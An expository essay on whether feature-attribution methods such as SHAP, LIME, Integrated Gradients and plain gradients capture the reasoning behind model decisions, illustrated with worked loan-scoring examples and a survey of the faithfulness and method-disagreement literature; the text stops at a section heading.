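# Whether feature-attribution explanations capture the reasoning behind AI decisions

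## What a feature attribution says, and what "reasoning" can mean

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into an output using settings learned from past cases instead of rules a programmer wrote. The inputs are called features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a text, or a region of an image. Lenders now routinely use feature attributions to account for credit decisions, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). People disagree about what exactly the numbers explain.

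*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical applicant who asks why a lender refused them a loan. The lender's software can draw on four scores from SHAP, which is among the best-known attribution methods, along with LIME and Integrated Gradients. The scores are −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an annual income of $28,000, −0.15 for $10,000 of existing debt, and +0.10 for length of employment. A negative score means that the feature pushed the output towards refusal, and a positive score means that it pushed the output towards approval.

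The applicant will probably read the list as the reasons for the refusal, and perhaps as advice to earn more and owe less. But the list does not show how much more income would be enough, or whether any amount would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, warns particularly against reading attributions causally. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of comparison cases, and the numbers show what changing a feature would do only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A loan officer may treat the same list as a colleague's argument for refusing and check whether the reasons are good. To an engineer, it is a fact about a mathematical function, useful mainly if an odd feature appears near the top.

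*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a guide to explanation methods from IBM Research, starts from these differences. In its loan example, a refused applicant wants the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision, while a loan officer wants to know whether the model's recommendation is justified. For the applicant, the guide recommends a method that picks out a minimal set of facts sufficient for the refusal, together with facts whose absence the refusal depended on. For the officer, it recommends showing a few similar applicants for comparison. It does not recommend a list of scores for either of them.

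The same guide uses some standard terms. The list of four scores is a *local* explanation because it concerns one output, whereas a *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. The list is also *post-hoc* because a separate method produces it after training, without changing the model. Some post-hoc methods fit an *approximation model*, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, either over all inputs or only near the input in question. LIME fits its approximation only near that input.

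### Four meanings of "the reasoning behind the decision"

The applicant, the officer and the engineer could all say they want "the reasoning behind the decision", but that phrase has at least four meanings.

"Reasoning" can mean *which inputs influenced the output*. Researchers can test a claim of this kind by changing the named features and checking whether the output changes.

"Reasoning" can mean the *internal process*, the sequence of intermediate calculations by which the model gets from input to output. A description of that process is correct if someone tracing the model's calculations would find the steps described.

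"Reasoning" can mean the model's *decision rule*, the conditions on the features and their combinations under which it gives a certain output. Anyone who has the rule can predict whether the model would accept or refuse a new applicant without running it.

"Reasoning" can also mean the model's *reasons*, in the sense in which people have reasons. If a loan officer turns down an applicant for fear that the instalments would take up most of their wages, that fear is the officer's reason. It must have influenced the decision at the time, rather than being a justification someone supplied later. Whether a model has anything that could pass this test is contested.

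Two people can give the same facts the same weight and still reason differently. For example, two loan officers might look at the same facts, give income and debt equal weight, and refuse the same people, while one thinks about whether the applicant can afford the payments and the other about what the branch's auditor will accept. If asked which facts counted and how much, they would give identical answers.

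Two programs can have the same decision rule, meaning that their outputs always agree, even if their internal processes have almost nothing in common. For example, one program might multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, while the other looks up the answer in an enormous table that covers every possible applicant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many tests of explanations rest on an unspoken assumption that two models make the same predictions exactly when they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is true almost by definition if "reasoning" means the decision rule, but the two programs are a counterexample if it means the internal process.

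Two decisions can also have the same influences but follow different rules. Suppose one bank refuses people who have both a low income and high debts, and another refuses people who have either. Both banks refuse an applicant with both problems, and "income and debt, in equal parts" fairly describes what influenced each decision. But if the applicant had a low income and no debts, only the second bank would refuse them.

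In principle, one could work out the decision rule from the full internal process, and then work out from the rule which inputs matter. Going from influence to rule, or from rule to process, requires further information. Reasons are not part of this order, as the example of the two officers shows.

### A model whose scores leave little out

For one kind of model a list of scores comes close to being the whole story. Suppose a bank uses this formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

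score = 200 + 4 × income − 5 × debt + 6 × years in current job

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 340. The average applicant scores 390. Someone who earns $28,000, owes $14,000 and has spent seven years in their job scores 284, so the bank rejects them. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average for that feature.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight × difference |
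|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | +4 | 28 | 50 | −88 |
| Debt ($1,000s) | −5 | 14 | 8 | −30 |
| Years in job | +6 | 7 | 5 | +12 |

The three contributions add up to −106, the gap between 284 and 390. More elaborate methods would give the same contributions if the features were statistically independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value (the quantity SHAP estimates) equals the weight times the difference from the average. Income and debt are usually not independent, so the scores can differ from this product, depending on how a method handles a feature whose value it treats as unknown.

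With that caveat, the −88 can be a step in the computation itself. The bank could rewrite its formula as 390 + 4 × (income − 50) − 5 × (debt − 8) + 6 × (years − 5) and get the same result for every applicant. A program in that form would calculate the attribution for income as one of its steps. A reader who knows the averages can also recover the decision rule. Dividing −88 by −22, the applicant's difference from the average income, gives the weight of 4, and the same method works for debt and years. Given the pass mark, the reader can then predict the bank's answer to anybody, so one local explanation is enough to reconstruct the global one. The formula also satisfies another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg say lies behind much of the field, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other.

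The list still lacks reasons, because the arithmetic does not show why a year in the same job should be worth six points. US lending rules do not require those reasons either. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, requires the lender to name the principal factors that its system actually scored, such as "length of residence", but not to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

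One way of picking the factors that the same commentary accepts is the calculation in the table, which finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares the refused applicant with applicants who only just passed. Suppose that those applicants average $33,000 in income, $3,000 in debt and five years in the job, which gives a score of 347. Compared with them, our applicant's income contributes −20 and debt −55, so debt is now the leading reason, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) ask "the contribution compared to what?" and use salary in a loan decision as their example. A lender's model can only process people who have some salary, so measuring a salary's contribution requires another salary to compare it with, and it is unclear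 which one to choose. Even in the most favorable case, then, the scores depend on a *reference input*, and a reader who does not know the reference can misread them.

The dispute is mostly about models for which no such formula exists. If the bank's rule counted debt only for applicants earning under $30,000, debt would no longer have a single weight, but an attribution method would still return a single number for it. A reader who saw only the list of attributions could not tell which rule produced it.

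Many models in use are much further from the plain formula than that. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Among the firms that already used AI, 64% explained their models with Shapley-based scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an Indian bank that uses a model of several hundred trees and whose regulator requires the main reason for a rejection in writing. The bank has no coefficient to report, so it can name the feature that a local approximation ranks highest, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan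 officer write a sentence afterward.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The loan officer's sentence might completely satisfy the applicant and yet have no connection with what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation as *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

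They also invent a system to show how easily the two properties get confused. It highlights parts of a text as the grounds for the model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer, so neither users' approval nor their success is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg even say that human judgement has no place in testing for faithfulness, because if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation.

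Practitioners do not always test whether explanations are faithful. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6%. To evaluate their explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility. Another 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but the four loan scores show why people may accept an explanation without testing it. Most people would expect a poor credit score, a low income and some debt to lead to a refusal, so the list is convincing before anyone has checked it against the model. An actual reason can also seem implausible. The CFPB commentary gives "age of automobile" as an actual reason for denial that a lender must disclose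 even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model somewhere, and anyone who looks for a counterexample can nearly always find one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

It is harder to say what an explanation must be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that it must be faithful to the model's reasoning process, then immediately ask what that process is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts a persuasive explanation as a failure if it misses the intermediate computations that influenced the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) instead requires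 faithfulness to the model's behaviour on a particular input. These standards differ because an accurate account of behaviour fits the adding program and the table of stored answers equally well, while an accurate account of the computation can fit only one of them.

The tests differ accordingly, even those that look only at behaviour. One common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important, and the explanation scores well if the model's confidence drops a lot. Another keeps only those words, and the explanation scores well if confidence drops only a little. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, but they do not conclude that one test is broken. In their view, "faithful" is only partly specified, and whoever uses the word has to add what the explanation is supposed to show about the model. For the four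 loan scores, that means first settling whether the lender offers them as an account of influence, the internal process, the decision rule or reasons.

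## How attribution scores are computed

What a score can be an account of depends on the arithmetic that produced it, and the best-known methods do quite different arithmetic. The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a lender rates the risk of a loan with the formula

risk = debt² × term

where debt is in tens of thousands of dollars and term is the length of the loan in years. An applicant who owes $20,000 and wants five years to repay gets 2² × 5 = 20 points. As a reference input, take someone who owes $10,000 and wants a one-year loan, and who gets 1 point. The gap between them is 19 points. Mixing the two people's values gives two more cases:

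| | One-year loan | Five-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of debt | 1 | 5 |
| $20,000 of debt | 4 | 20 |

Debt and loan length interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The extra $10,000 of debt adds 3 points for a one-year loan and 15 points for a five-year loan. A method that gives debt a single score must either combine the 3 and the 15 or measure something else.

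### The gradient

The gradient measures something else. For each feature, it is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. In symbols, the score of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ at the applicant's own values. The method needs the model and the applicant, and no reference:

- debt: 2 × debt × term = 2 × 2 × 5 = 20
- term: debt² = 2² = 4

Near this applicant, risk rises by 20 points per additional $10,000 of debt and 4 points per additional year. The gradient is accurate for small changes, predicting that another $1,000 of debt would take the risk to 22, when it would actually be 22.05. It is a poor guide to large changes. With $10,000 less debt, the applicant's risk would fall by 15 points, but the gradient predicts a fall of 20. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the gradient as a linear model fitted to a region of size zero, well defined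 but with limited predictive power.

The scores also depend on units. If the lender recorded debt in thousands of dollars, the score for debt would be 2 instead of 20, lower than the score for term. A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's value, which gives 2 × 20 = 40 for debt and 5 × 4 = 20 for term, whatever the units. But these products add up to 60, three times the risk they are supposed to explain.

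The gradient can even be near zero for a feature that accounts for the entire output. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. By x = 1, the curve has flattened to a slope of 0.034. Tree-based credit models have no useful gradient because their outputs change in jumps.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, gets around the flattening by adding up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. With x for the applicant and x′ for the reference, the score of feature i is

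(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As the number α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant, debt and term rise together in a straight line. The method takes the gradient at each point along this line, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its values at the applicant and the reference.

| Position on the path | Debt | Term | Slope for debt | Slope for term |
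|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Halfway (α = ½) | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| End (α = 1) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Average over the whole path | | | 9.67 | 2.33 |

Debt differs from the reference by 1 unit, so its score is 9.67. Term differs by 4 years, so its score is 4 × 2.33 ≈ 9.33. The two scores add up to 19, the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference.

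Nobody can do the integral by hand for a real network, so software approximates it with a sum over a limited number of points. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which benchmarks attribution methods on tabular data, uses 50 points and takes the gradient at the far end of each step. On the loan model, that procedure would give 9.85 and 9.45, whose sum is 0.3 too high.

The straight line is only one possible path, and others can divide the same 19 points differently. If debt rises first, while the term is still one year, debt gets 3 points (from 1 to 4) and term then gets 16 (from 4 to 20). If the term lengthens first, term gets 4 points and debt gets 15. The total is the same either way because it depends only on where the path starts and ends.

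### LIME

LIME dates from 2016 and needs no gradients, so it works on any model whose outputs one can query. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, sets out how it chooses its local approximation g of the complex model f. In its usual form it minimises

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Each sample z is a variant of the input with some features switched off. Samples closer to the input get larger weights, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for instance by limiting how many features g may use. When g is linear, its coefficients are the scores.

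For the loan model, "on" can mean that a feature keeps the applicant's value and "off" that it takes the reference's value. With two features, there are only four samples, and no penalty is needed. The user chooses the weights, and here each feature that is off halves a sample's weight.

| Kept from the applicant | Risk | Weight | Value of the fitted linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and term | 20 | 1 | 18.67 |
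| Debt only | 4 | ½ | 6.67 |
| Term only | 5 | ½ | 7.67 |
| Neither | 1 | ¼ | −4.33 |

The best fit is −4.33 + 11 × (debt on) + 12 × (term on), so the scores are 11 for debt and 12 for term. They add up to 23 instead of 19, and the linear model gets even the applicant's own risk wrong by 1.33 points. These errors arise because a sum of two separate effects cannot match four outputs that contain an interaction, so least squares spreads the error across them.

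The weights define the neighbourhood, meaning which variants of the input count as close. If each switched-off feature cut the weight to a quarter, the scores would be 12.6 and 13.6, even though the model and the applicant would be the same.

With many features there are too many combinations to try, so LIME samples them at random, which makes its scores vary from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of SHAP and LIME, accounts for this by first measuring how much each method's scores change when only the random seed changes. For numerical features, LIME can also vary the values continuously instead of switching them. In that paper, LIME's coefficients measure the change in output per standard deviation of the feature in the training data, which is closer to a gradient than to the table above.

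### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) treats features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts with no features known and adds them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. That change depends on which features were added before, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders.

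In the loan model, debt and term can be added in two orders. If debt comes first, it adds 3 points and term then adds 16. If term comes first, it adds 4 and debt then adds 15. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (3 + 15) / 2 = 9 for debt and (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 for term. The two orders correspond to the two cornered paths from the discussion of Integrated Gradients.

For d features the general formula is

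φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. With two features, the first bracket is always ½.

The number of subsets doubles with each feature and passes a million at twenty, so SHAP software usually estimates the values. KernelSHAP does this using LIME's regression with prescribed weights. A sample with m of the d features on gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)], where C(d, m) is the number of ways of choosing m features from d. This weight is infinite for the samples with all features on or all features off, so the linear model must match those two outputs exactly. On the loan model, the constant must therefore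 be 1 and the two scores must add up to 19, and the best fit is again 9 and 10. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for tree-based models, including the gradient-boosted ones common in finance.

LIME and SHAP are thus closely related. In this example, both average the 3 and the 15. SHAP counts them equally, while LIME, with the weights chosen above, counts the 15 twice as heavily because it arises when the other feature keeps the applicant's value. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such weighting schemes and conclude that none is better than the others until we know what the explanation is for.

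| Method | Debt | Term | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20 | 4 | (no meaning) | Change in risk per further $10,000 or further year, close to this applicant |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.67 | 9.33 | 19 | Share of the 19-point gap if debt and term rise together from the reference |
| LIME | 11 | 12 | 23 | Effect of each feature in the linear model that best fits the weighted samples |
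| Shapley value | 9 | 10 | 19 | Average effect of adding the feature, over both orders |

Debt scores five times as high as term in the first row and only slightly higher in the second, while term scores higher in the last two. All the numbers are correct. If the lender had to name one principal reason for a refusal, the reason would depend on which method its software used.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

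Changing the reference can change which feature scores highest, as it did for the bank in the last section, and it can also remove a feature from the explanation. If the reference person had also wanted a five-year loan, both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value would give debt 15 points and term 0. Term would score zero because it does not differ from the reference, even though it would still multiply the applicant's risk by five.

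This effect is easy to overlook in images. A method can't remove a pixel from an image, so it has to replace the pixel with another value, and Mittelstadt and colleagues show how two common replacements affect the scores. With a plain grey reference, grey pixels appear to have no effect, however much the classifier relies on them, because replacing grey with grey changes nothing. A blurred copy of the image keeps the colours but loses the fine texture, so only texture seems to matter, and a reader could conclude that the classifier ignores colour.

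Computing SHAP scores also requires choosing a *value function*, the term v(S) in the formula, which defines the model's output when only the features in S are known. The loan example filled in the unknown features with one reference person's values. More often, software averages the output over many people's values, in one of two ways. It can take the unknown features from other people's records regardless of the known features, or only from the records of people who share the known values. The two methods give the same result when the features are statistically independent.

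When features are dependent, the results can differ sharply. Suppose half of the lender's customers owe $10,000 and want one year, and the other half owe $20,000 and want five. The lender now drops the term from its formula, leaving risk = debt². The average score is then 2.5 and our applicant's is 4, so there are 1.5 points to divide. Filling in the unknowns independently gives all 1.5 to debt. Under the conditional rule, each feature gets 0.75, even though the formula doesn't use term, because a five-year term implies a debt of $20,000.

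The independent rule also has a drawback. With the original formula, it would run the model on someone with $10,000 of debt and a five-year loan, a kind of customer the lender has never had. A trained model's output for such a person may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which rule to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent rule for almost all uses, because the conditional rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, because the independent rule relies on implausible cases. Someone checking whether a lender's formula uses a feature needs the independent rule, while someone asking what a feature reveals about the likely output needs the conditional rule.

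### Completeness, linearity and uniqueness

Two mathematical properties are often given as reasons to trust attribution scores. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

When SHAP averages over many people, the average output replaces f(x′). Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because the changes due to each feature along a path add up to the total change. Shapley values satisfy it because, whatever order the features are added in, the resulting changes add up to the difference between the reference output and the full output. The gradient does not satisfy completeness, and LIME generally does not.

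Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. On the loan model, where the scores must sum to 19, the splits 3 and 16, 15 and 4, 9.67 and 9.33, and 9 and 10 all satisfy completeness, as would 19 and 0.

*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, f = a × g + b × h, then each feature's score for f is a times its score for g plus b times its score for h, as long as the reference and the value function stay the same. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all have this property, and so does LIME if its samples stay fixed and it uses no penalty. Linearity lets one score each tree in a gradient-boosted model separately and add up the results. Linearity holds for the trees' sum, but generally not for a probability or a yes-or-no decision that the lender derives from that sum.

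Shapley proved that, for a given value function, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies completeness, linearity and two further conditions: features that add the same amount to every subset get equal scores (symmetry), and a feature that never adds anything gets zero. The loan model shows how the proof works. Of its 19 points, debt adds 3 by itself, term adds 4 by itself, and the other 12 appear only when both take the applicant's values. The zero condition and completeness assign the 3 to debt and the 4 to term. Symmetry splits the 12 evenly. Linearity lets us add the pieces, which gives 9 for debt and 10 for term. Integrated Gradients splits the same 12 points into 6.67 and 5.33 because it also uses the model's outputs at intermediate values, such as a debt of $15,000, which the value function leaves out.

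The theorem therefore guarantees less than its reputation suggests. It applies only once someone has chosen a value function, and Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sundararajan and Najmi that distinguishes four "Shapley values" for explaining models. The even split that gives debt 6 of the 12 joint points comes from the symmetry condition, and nothing in the lender's formula corresponds to it. Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness theorems, which also hold only within a chosen class of methods. It gives equal scores to any two networks that compute the same function. A later section discusses this property and impossibility theorems about predicting a model's behaviour from such scores.

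The version of the theorem usually repeated in machine learning also contains an error. Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP from completeness, a condition that missing features score zero, and *consistency*, which requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, its score must be at least as high. They claimed that symmetry follows from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample and proves uniqueness with symmetry restored as a condition. In the loan model, a rule that always adds debt before term yields scores of 3 and 16, which meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but is not the Shapley value. The fix is easy, but it shows that treating features evenly is an assumption.

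### How far the methods disagree

Real models have more features than the loan formula, and researchers have measured how much the methods disagree on such models. According to Sarpong and Commey, a study of six methods found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

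The figure refers to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three gradient methods on criminal-risk, credit, news and image data. It reports averages and distributions for pairs of methods on each dataset, not a single overall median, and the results vary widely between pairs. LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions of an image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had an average of 0.001 when scoring single pixels. For a neural network with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants. On news texts, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same position. "Below 0.5"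 fairly describes many of these comparisons, but it may not hold for a particular pair.

Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so too few samples is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, and their reasons included that the paper on Integrated Gradients "came after gradients".

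Rank correlation, though, ignores how far apart the scores are. On the loan model, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value have a rank correlation of −1 because they put the two features in opposite orders, although their scores differ by less than one point in 19. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found that in most cases none of the methods they tried on language models agreed. They concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of a method. Low agreement between two methods does not show which of them, if either, is wrong.

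Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement on neural networks than on logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods make different errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods with different references, paths or value functions compute different quantities, and that their disagreement reflects those choices rather than the model. The effect of complexity fits both accounts. In a model without curvature or interactions, the extra debt would add the same number of points in every case, so all ways of averaging would give the same result.

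The pattern of agreement between pairs of methods favours the second account. On the criminal-risk data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, which also measures contributions. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. Sarpong and Commey recommend three steps before calling a difference a real disagreement: check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their references and value functions, and then estimate the sampling error. An applicant who receives only a list of scores cannot carry out these steps.

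## How typologies of explanation classify feature attribution

The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute different quantities, but researchers usually group them under a label such as "post-hoc explanation" or "local approximation". The label implies what the numbers explain. Most classifications treat feature attribution as a type of explanation that is not claimed to describe the model's internal process, but at least one treats it as a type that is. Integrated Gradients fits several of these classifications badly.

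### How a model works and how it behaves

Much of this literature starts from a division that Lipton drew in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Some techniques make a model *transparent*, which means that they help people see how it works. Others are *post-hoc* and extract some further information from a model that may stay opaque. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and the bank's points formula from the first section (200 + 4 × income − 5 × debt + 6 × years in job) has all of them:

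- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's settings and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For the bank's formula, this takes a minute with a pencil.
- *Decomposability*: each input, setting and calculation makes sense by itself. The 6 in the formula is what a year in the same job is worth.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution.

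(Many experimenters use "simulatability" differently, for how well someone with an explanation can predict a model's outputs. Later sections use it that way.)

Lipton doubts that any type of model has these properties automatically. Nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of features in their head, and its weights can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Human brains have none of the three properties, yet people's explanations of their own decisions can still be informative. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the three properties to sort the models it compares.

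Lipton classifies saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, as post-hoc, and the other attribution methods belong in the same category. He says that post-hoc interpretations "often" do not show precisely how a model works, and that the division between transparency and post-hoc interpretation "is not absolute". Mittelstadt and colleagues adopt the division in their 2019 paper without these qualifications. They write that transparency concerns how a model functions internally, while post-hoc explanations do not try to reveal this and concern only how the model behaved and why. This confuses when someone produces an explanation with what the explanation is about, since a researcher who traces the calculations inside a trained network is also working post hoc.

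Among post-hoc methods, Mittelstadt and colleagues are most interested in approximations, which can be global or local. The two popular kinds are decision trees and linear or gradient-based approximations, which give each feature a single weight. Whoever builds an approximation has to trade off its simplicity, its accuracy, and the range of inputs it covers.

The lender's formula from the last section, risk = debt² × term, shows the trade-off. For the applicant with $20,000 of debt and a five-year loan, the gradient yields a very simple approximation:

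risk ≈ 20 + 20 × (debt − 2) + 4 × (term − 5)

This is nearly right for an applicant who owes another $1,000. For the reference person (debt 1, term 1), it gives −16, but the true risk is 1 and the lender's formula cannot produce a negative number. Mittelstadt and colleagues mean this kind of failure when they call most such explanations, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading".

### Attributions as scientific models

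The 2019 paper mainly argues that these approximations resemble scientific models more than the explanations people give each other. For example, schools teach Newtonian physics and engineers use it daily, although it fails at very small and very large scales. GPS satellites would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored relativity. Physicists don't see these failures as a flaw in Newton's laws because they know where the laws stop working.

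Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe what users of a model need to know. A *positive analogy* is a property that the model is known to share with the thing it represents, a *negative analogy* is one that it is known not to share, and a *neutral analogy* is one that is not yet known to be shared or not. In the gradient's approximation of the loan formula, one positive analogy is that risk rises with debt. A negative analogy is that the approximation adds the effects of debt and term, whereas the lender multiplies them. For someone who has only the two scores, nearly everything else is neutral, including whether another $50,000 of debt would count at the same rate as another $1,000.

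An engineer can turn neutral analogies into positive or negative ones by running the model on more cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore think approximations are useful to experts, who can treat them as a do-it-yourself kit for answering "what if" questions. A refused applicant usually gets the scores but no way to test such questions. The approximation will be "at best" incomprehensible to applicants, and at worst misleading, unless they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its accuracy is unknown. Mittelstadt and colleagues also criticize researchers in the field for generally not testing their approximations or working out the range over which they hold.

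This objection is about how people use approximations, and a lender could partly address it by publishing the range with the scores. The next section covers philosophers who go further and defend simplified models as explanations in their own right.

### The bee, the fly and the spider

Even within the range it covers, an explanation that gives each feature a single weight can misdescribe a classifier. Mittelstadt and colleagues show this with an example about insects from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

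Suppose someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has only three wings, they will still think it is a bee, but one that has lost a wing. If they learn that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. How much the wings matter therefore depends on the size of the change, a problem the paper calls curvature. The same person will accept that the creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is then unclear whether the belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both. This is a problem of dependency, which the last section called an interaction.

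Attribution methods can give the same features different scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "spider" and 0 for anything else, and we compare a spider with a bee on two features, legs and wings. Giving the spider either the bee's legs or its wings changes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. Giving the bee either the spider's legs or its lack of wings leaves the output at 0, so each feature scores 0. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which both can be changed and gives each ½, which implies that the output depends weakly on both. All three pairs of scores are correct by their own definitions, but none shows that the legs and wings must both change for the bee to be classified as a spider.

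The paper concludes more generally that linear models cannot represent such dependencies accurately. That is true of the weights, but a method that also scored pairs of features could represent this dependency.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller points out that in social science, "attribution" means identifying the causes of something, which is only one part of explaining. The explainer also has to choose among the causes and communicate them to someone. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Miller's review for three characteristics of everyday explanations. They are *contrastive*, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They are *selective*, because people expect one or two causes out of a very long list. And they are *social*, because the explainer adapts them to what the other person already knows and can answer follow-up questions.

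Feature attributions share some properties with the explanations people give each other. SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain the difference between a model's output and a reference output. But the software's designer normally picks the reference, while an applicant may want to know why they were refused when their neighbour was accepted. Software can also be selective by showing only the top few features, but it usually chooses them by weight, while a person would also consider what the listener cares about and finds surprising. A printed list of scores also gives the listener no way to ask follow-up questions.

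Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, a method they had themselves proposed a year earlier. The software searches for an input c that is close to the applicant's input x but gets the desired output T, by solving

min over c, max over λ: λ × (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where d measures distance and a large λ forces the output to reach T. If our lender accepted any risk up to 10, one counterfactual would be "with a loan of two and a half years, your risk would have been 10". This is exactly true of the formula, since 2² × 2.5 = 10, and nobody needs to ask how far an approximation extends. But it describes a single point. An applicant who needs five years learns nothing useful from it, and the explainer who chooses the point has some power over what the applicant comes to believe. Nor do all philosophers agree that explanations must be contrastive. The paper cites David-Hillel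 Ruben, who doubts it and thinks traditional theories can handle contrasts anyway.

### Functionality, behaviour and partial explanations

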